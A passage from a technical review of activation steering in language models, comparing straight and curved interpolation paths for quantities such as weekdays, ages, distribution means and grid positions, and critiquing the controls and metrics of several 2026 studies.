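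*Don't Ask* (2026) comes a little closer to quantities because its outcome is a number. It steered models along probes for concepts such as interest while they rated themselves, and the rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. It fits a straight line to the ratings at three steering strengths (negative, zero and positive), which shows the direction of the effect but little about its shape.

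Steering a model to a particular year leaves less room for error than steering it towards a behaviour. Once a model always acknowledges the user's work, steering it slightly harder does no harm until the text becomes incoherent. But if the target is 1985, overshooting by twenty years is a failure even when the text is fluent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that a feature often needs to be only partly linear for steering to work. Setting a date requires more than partial linearity, though that may be enough to make a model more polite.

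The units of the dose also need care. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) points out that the typical length of an activation differs by orders of magnitude between models and grows with depth, so it expresses doses relative to the size of differences in the model's own activations. For a quantity, the encoding direction from the covariance formula gives a more natural unit, because its length is the change in the activation per year. Adding ten times that vector should add ten years if the encoding is straight and evenly spaced and the model relies on it alone. El-Shangiti and colleagues discard this length when they divide by ‖v‖, and Heinzerling and Inui rescale their range to between −1 and 1, so neither experiment shows how far the answer moves after an edit that should add ten years.

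Other experiments used much larger edits than we would expect from this unit. Modell multiplied the fitted curve by 100, and Levy and Geva multiplied a reversed digit by 19. Levy and Geva suggest that the model holds other copies of the number, which would explain the large edits. Suppose later layers average four copies of a song's year and the researcher edits one. Moving that copy by ten years shifts the average by only two and a half. To shift the average by ten, the researcher has to move the copy by forty, which leaves a 1975 song with one copy at 2015 and three at 1975.

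Heinzerling and Inui shift activations across a window of layers and tokens, which probably reaches more of the copies but makes the size of the shift harder to interpret. If each shift adds to the residual stream, shifts at five layers add up to about five times the nominal displacement. The range from −1 to 1 would then extend well past the values that real entities take, which may partly explain why the model gives a town the population of the world.

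## Interpolating between two values: straight and curved paths

Steering with multiples of one vector requires guessing how far to push, which fixing both ends of the move avoids. For example, a researcher could compute the average activation for songs from 1965 and the average for songs from 2005, then replace another song's activation with successive points on a path between the two averages. The path interpolates if the model's answers pass through 1975, 1985 and 1995 along the way, but not if they jump from 1965 to 2005, even though the edit works at both ends.

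A linear probe can't distinguish these outcomes, because on a straight path its reading changes at a constant rate from the start value to the end value, whatever the network does with the activations in between. In the earlier example of seven tent-shaped detectors for release years, the detectors for 1960, 1970, 2000 and 2010 are each at 0.25 halfway along the straight line from 1965 to 2005. A probe reads 1985 there, but the detectors for 1980 and 1990, which a real 1985 song activates, are both off. Testing whether a path interpolates therefore requires checking the model's outputs.

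### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B (2024). They asked it 49 questions about days (which day comes a few days after Monday), 84 about months (which month comes a few months after January), 48 about letters (which letter comes one or two places after M) and 909 about ages (how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice).

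They recorded the activation on the last token after layer 28 (layers are numbered 0 to 31), reduced it to 64 principal components, and averaged it over all questions with the same correct answer, so the average for Friday covers "four days after Monday" and "two days after Wednesday". Then they drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages in order. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

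They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The Hellinger distance between two such lists p and q is

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that don't overlap. Because it can't exceed 1, a confident "Monday" may be almost as far from a confident "Tuesday" as from a confident "Thursday". Adding up many small steps along the output curve avoids this. The outputs for the seven days also form a loop, since the model puts most of its probability on one day and much of the rest on that day's neighbours.

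The table compares distances between activations with distances along the output curve. It also lists an energy score (lower is better) for the steering experiment described below.

| Task | Values | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight lines | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
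| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

High correlations along the curves are to be expected, because both curves pass through the same values in the same order. In each space, the distance between two letters along the curve is the sum of the steps between them, so it grows with the number of steps. Even if the step lengths varied independently by 30 per cent in each space, the correlation for 24 letters would typically be about 0.98. The low correlations for straight lines are more informative. Two ages can be far apart along the curve but close together in a straight line, so the curve must bend a great deal.

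For the steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues took up to 50 pairs of values per task and placed 50 points along each path between them. They put each point in turn into the last token's activation and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On the straight path, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, words outside the task's set of values sometimes had more probability than any value in it. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a short account of the same work, reports that the straight path for weekdays led the model to predict words that aren't days.

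The energy score measures how far each output is from anything the model produces without intervention. For an output p, it takes the nearest point q on the output curve and computes

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

This is zero when the two match. On average, the straight path scored 2.8 times as high as the curved one. The paper's appendix describes each score as a sum over the 50 points. If that description is right, the typical overlap with a natural output, Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), differed only slightly for weekdays, at about 0.99 on the curved path and 0.98 on the straight one. For ages, it was about 0.90 on the curved path and 0.76 on the straight one.

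Energy also doesn't measure the order of the outputs. A path that produced a confident "Monday" for its first half and a confident "Friday" for its second would score almost zero because both outputs are natural, even though it would skip every day in between. The evidence for interpolation is therefore the sequence of answers in the researchers' plots. The energy scores show only that the outputs along the way were fairly normal.

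### Why a straight path can skip values

A flat circle wouldn't cause the jumps. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the logit for each day is ten times the dot product of the activation with that day's position. At Monday's position, the model gives Monday a probability of 96 per cent. The point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre, on the side of Tuesday and Wednesday, so those two days get 40 per cent each, and Monday and Thursday get 9 per cent each. Along the straight path, the most likely day still changes in the right order, but the probabilities are more spread out on the way.

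If every day instead has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the factor of ten stays the same, Monday and Thursday get 49 per cent each at the halfway point and Tuesday gets 0.3 per cent, so the path jumps from Monday to Thursday. The results for Llama look more like this case, which suggests that by layer 28 the days differ in many more dimensions than the two in which they form a circle. The theory based on word counts leads to a similar arrangement, in which January is not much farther from July than from February.

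Straight paths should work well over short distances. If a quantity lies on a semicircle, a straight path between two points ten degrees apart departs from the curve by at most 0.4 per cent of the radius, while a straight path from end to end passes through the centre. Goodfire accepts that straight-line steering works for a concept that lies on a straight line. For weekdays, the straight-line correlation was 0.89, as high as the correlation along the curve for months, but the straight path still skipped days. A high correlation between distances is therefore not enough to predict that a straight path will pass through the values in between.

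### A curve drawn through the test values

The most obvious objection is that the researchers fitted the curve to the values it has to reproduce. The spline passes exactly through the average activation for every value. Between Monday and Thursday, it includes the average for questions whose answer is Tuesday, and putting that average into the network should produce "Tuesday". The straight line does not pass through these intermediate averages. In the paper's example of a path from age 36 to age 91, 50 points cover 55 years, so nearly every point on the curve lies within about half a year of one of the averages.

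A fairer comparison for the spline would be a chain of straight segments joining each average to the next. The chain would use the same labels and pass through the same averages, so any remaining advantage of the spline would come from its smooth bends. Another good control would be to leave some averages out of the fit, such as every age ending in 5, and check whether the path still produces those ages. Wurgaft and colleagues report neither control. For weekdays, most of the 50 points fall between averages, so that experiment tests more than the averages themselves, but a chain of segments would probably give much the same outputs at those points.

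An experiment in the opposite direction partly answers the objection. The researchers chose a route along the output curve, marked 20 target outputs on it, and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. The search started from the straight line between the two averages, could change only the first 32 principal components, and made no use of the fitted activation curve. It still found bent paths. To measure how close such a path came to the activation curve, they used a version of R²:

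R² = 1 − Σ (distance from path to curve)² / Σ (distance from path to its own mean)².

The paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24.

This is good evidence that the bend isn't just a product of the spline. If many different activations could produce a given output, the search might have ended at any of them, but it ended nearer to the curve than to the line it started from. However, the score ignores deviations outside the directions the curve extends in, and the match is loose when the values are ages. The target outputs also came from a curve through the average output for each value. The result therefore supports a path that passes through the right regions in order, but it doesn't show whether that path is a smooth curve or a chain of segments.

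Goodfire finds the agreement striking because a path through activation space could have changed the output in messy, unrelated ways. The agreement would be more surprising in an early layer. Only three layers remain after layer 28, and the last token's activation already determines most of the answer, so similar activations should give similar outputs.

### Steering an answer or a quantity

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept. This makes the experiment easier to interpret but narrows what it tests. They grouped the activations by correct answer and intervened just before the model answered, so they changed the answer itself rather than a quantity the model still had to use. By contrast, when Engels and colleagues changed the starting day in the early layers of two models, the models still had to do the addition. Wurgaft and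 colleagues leave control of such intermediate quantities to future work, along with abstract concepts and answers longer than one token.

Apart from curvature, the two kinds of path also differ in how much of the activation the researchers replaced. On the straight path they replaced all 4,096 numbers, while on the curved path they replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the activation from the question at hand. Within those 64 components, both paths lead to the same averages, so any benefit of curving has to show in the intermediate values. Outside them, the edits differ at every point, including the ends. This difference could account for some of the gap in energy, and a comparison that edits the same part of the activation on both paths would help settle how much.

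### Learning the path from the outputs

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison, although its main purpose is to avoid two requirements of the spline. Fitting the spline requires an average for every value, which in turn requires labelled questions. It also requires knowing in advance the order of the values and whether the last leads back to the first.

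Their approach treats every steering path as the shortest route under some measure of length. Riemannian geometry allows the length of a small step to depend on where one is and which way one moves. The length of a path x(t) is

L = ∫ √(x′(t)ᵀ G(x(t)) x′(t)) dt,

where the matrix G sets the cost of moving in each direction. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, the shortest route is a straight line. If movement is expensive wherever real activations are rare, the route bends to stay among them, roughly as the spline does. Oozeer and colleagues prefer a cost based on the outputs,

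G = JᵀJ + εI,

where J contains the rate at which each output changes as the activation moves, and ε is a small constant. Moving in a direction that leaves the outputs alone then costs almost nothing. Wurgaft and colleagues had written down the same formula.

Computing J requires working backwards through the rest of the network at every point, so Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network as a substitute. It compresses each activation to a short list of numbers, and is trained to make the distances between these lists match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. Training used about a thousand activations per task and required a list of possible answers, but no labels for the questions and no ordering of the answers. The researchers used the averages only as the start and end points of the test paths.

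They tested the method on the same four tasks and at the same layer, but with the instruction-tuned version of the model. In the table, "visited" is the share of intermediate values that became the model's top answer at some point on the path. The two papers seem to scale energy differently, so these energy scores are comparable only with each other.

| Measure | Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
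|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Straight | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Energy | Spline | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Energy | Learned | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |
| Target's probability at the end | Straight or spline | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| Target's probability at the end | Learned | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |
| Visited | Spline | 0.369 | 0.816 | 0.585 | 0.954 |
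| Visited | Learned | 0.631 | 0.504 | 0.282 | 0.139 |

Here the straight path and the spline both changed only the 64 principal components, and their energies are nearly the same. The spline is slightly better on weekdays and letters, and slightly worse on months and ages. This is the best evidence so far that straight paths do as well as curved ones, and much of the original gap may have come from how much of the activation each method replaced.

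But it's a weak test, because neither edit raised the target's probability above 0.14, even at the end of the path. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to editing only 64 components, but Wurgaft and colleagues edited the same number on the curved path and did move the model from value to value. One difference is that Oozeer and colleagues reworded each weekday question 21 ways, so more of their leading components may describe the wording and fewer the answer. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither set of energy scores reliably estimates what bending the path contributes.

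The learned path put more probability on the target in every task. Every path ends at the target's average, so this advantage came from replacing the whole activation, not from the route. Oozeer and colleagues partly concede this, and their other results support it. They tried 22 combinations of task and learned measure within the 64 components, and all of them performed like the straight line.

The low energy on weekdays, a twelfth of the baselines' score, is open to the same doubt. The obvious control is a straight line that also replaces the whole activation, which the researchers name as a direct follow-up. This control would be especially useful because the search for the shortest route starts from the straight line. When the researchers computed the exact cost for weekdays instead of the learned one, the scores were identical to every reported digit, and the two paths differed on average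 by 0.2 per cent of the distance between their ends. They take this as proof that the learned cost is faithful to the exact one. But the results would also agree if neither search had moved far from the straight line, and the paper doesn't report how far the paths are from it.

On ages, the task with the most values to interpolate, the learned path did worst. It had nearly three times the energy of the straight path and visited only 14 per cent of the ages in between, while the spline visited 95 per cent. The spline can stop at each value because it is given the order of the values. Without a prescribed order, the learned path got the model to the right final age but failed at interpolation.

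### Moving a mean without changing the spread

The best experiment on a more continuous quantity is in *The Shape of Beliefs*, where Llama 3.2 1B estimates the mean of a normal distribution (a bell curve) from whole numbers drawn from it. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely match that distribution. Researchers can therefore read the mean and the spread from these probabilities and check whether changing one also changes the other.

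Researchers took the average last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100, and moved in a straight line from the first towards the second. When the output's mean reached 500, its standard deviation was far above 100. It stayed much closer to 100 when they followed a spline through the average activations for intermediate means. The straight path's unintended effect on the standard deviation resembles the side effects of pushing along a single direction for birth years.

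This didn't have to happen. The logit for a number x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

−(x − μ)²/2σ² = −x²/2σ² + μx/σ² − μ²/2σ².

The last term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Changing the mean only adds a multiple of x to each logit. Apart from a rescaling step, the model computes its logits as weighted sums of the last activation's components, so it could place the activations for all the means along a straight line. The point halfway between 300 and 700 would then produce a perfect bell curve around 500 with a standard deviation of 100.

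Small departures from a perfect bell curve can spoil this. Suppose each distribution also spreads 4 per cent of its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999. Each distribution's standard deviation rises only to about 120, but averaging the two sets of logits gives a broad hump around 500 with a standard deviation of about 220. This may or may not be what happens in Llama, but it shows how a straight path can fail badly between two outputs that both look nearly normal.

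The model also produces a broad output when the mean of its input changes. In another experiment, the researchers gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to numbers with a mean of 700. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to settle again. So the model itself doesn't follow the curve of constant spread when it moves between the two means. A broad output is a sensible response to mixed evidence, but it counts as an error when the researcher wants to change only the mean.

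Paths built from probe weights worked less well than paths built from the activations. Linear classifiers identified the mean correctly 87 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. But adding the difference between the classifiers' weights for 700 and 300 also gave outputs whose spread was far from the intended one. A curved path built from the whole family of classifier weights kept the spread steady only from 300 to about 500, roughly half the range over which the classifiers worked.

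*The Shape of Beliefs* also tests whether the effects of the mean and the spread on the activations add up. The researchers fitted one curve for the mean, with the spread held at 100, and another for the spread, with the mean held at 500. Adding the two changes did not predict the average activations for other combinations of mean and spread. A path fitted at one spread may therefore be wrong at another, and a curve of release years fitted to songs might similarly not suit films. The main comparison has two weaknesses in common with the weekday experiment. The spline runs through the averages it has to reproduce, and the intervention comes at the very end of the network.

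Certainty can play the same role in the weekday task. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days to a weekday and found that it became less certain as the number grew. The averages formed a stack of rings, one for each range of added days. In the three rings with the smallest additions, moving around a ring changed the day in order and kept the model's uncertainty at about the level typical of that ring. A straight path across a ring would probably change the uncertainty as well as the day.

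### Positions, places and years

Readout and interpolation differ most in the small video model of a car in a valley. A linear probe recovers the car's position from the activations with an R² of about 0.95, but straight-line distances between those activations have a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the output curve. This is because the activation curve folds back on itself, so the far wall and the goal, at opposite ends of the track, have neighbouring activations.

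The figure of 0.06 needs some care because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "outputs" in this experiment from the distance between an activation and each point on the activation curve, rather than from the model's predictions. This almost guarantees that the two curves agree. The images the model generated are better evidence. The car in them moved smoothly when the activations followed the curve, but blurred and then jumped to its destination when they followed the straight line.

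Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 25 ordinary nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a 2,048-word random walk in which each word neighboured the one before. The model picks up the layout from the prompt and predicts neighbouring words. The researchers fitted a surface through the average activation for each square, using the known grid positions as coordinates. Moving along one coordinate of this surface shifted the predictions across the grid and left the other coordinate almost unchanged, while straight paths through activation space made the predictions jump. They found the same with 81 words arranged on a cylinder.

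Of these experiments, this one comes closest to setting latitude without changing longitude. It also shows that the approach doesn't depend on associations from training, since the layout existed only in the prompt. But the grid has only 25 places, the researchers knew where each one was, and the surface passes through all of them. There are tens of thousands of real towns, and a surface fitted to some of them would have to work for the rest.

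None of the three papers applies the test to calendar years or real coordinates. Modell steered release years using points from a fitted curve, but did not compare this with a straight path. The same songs could be used for that comparison in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. Each path would run from the average activation for songs from 1965 to the average for songs from 2005. The first would be a straight line, the second would connect the averages for the years in between with straight segments, and the third would be a smooth curve fitted without songs from the 1980s. All three should replace the same components of the activation.

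If a smooth curve fitted without any songs from the 1980s still produced 1985, that would be strong evidence that the model's own encoding is curved. If the chain did no better than the straight line, curvature would matter little for years. Asking the model for the song's date and whether it came out before or after another song would show whether the edit had changed a year that the model can use or only the number it was about to print.
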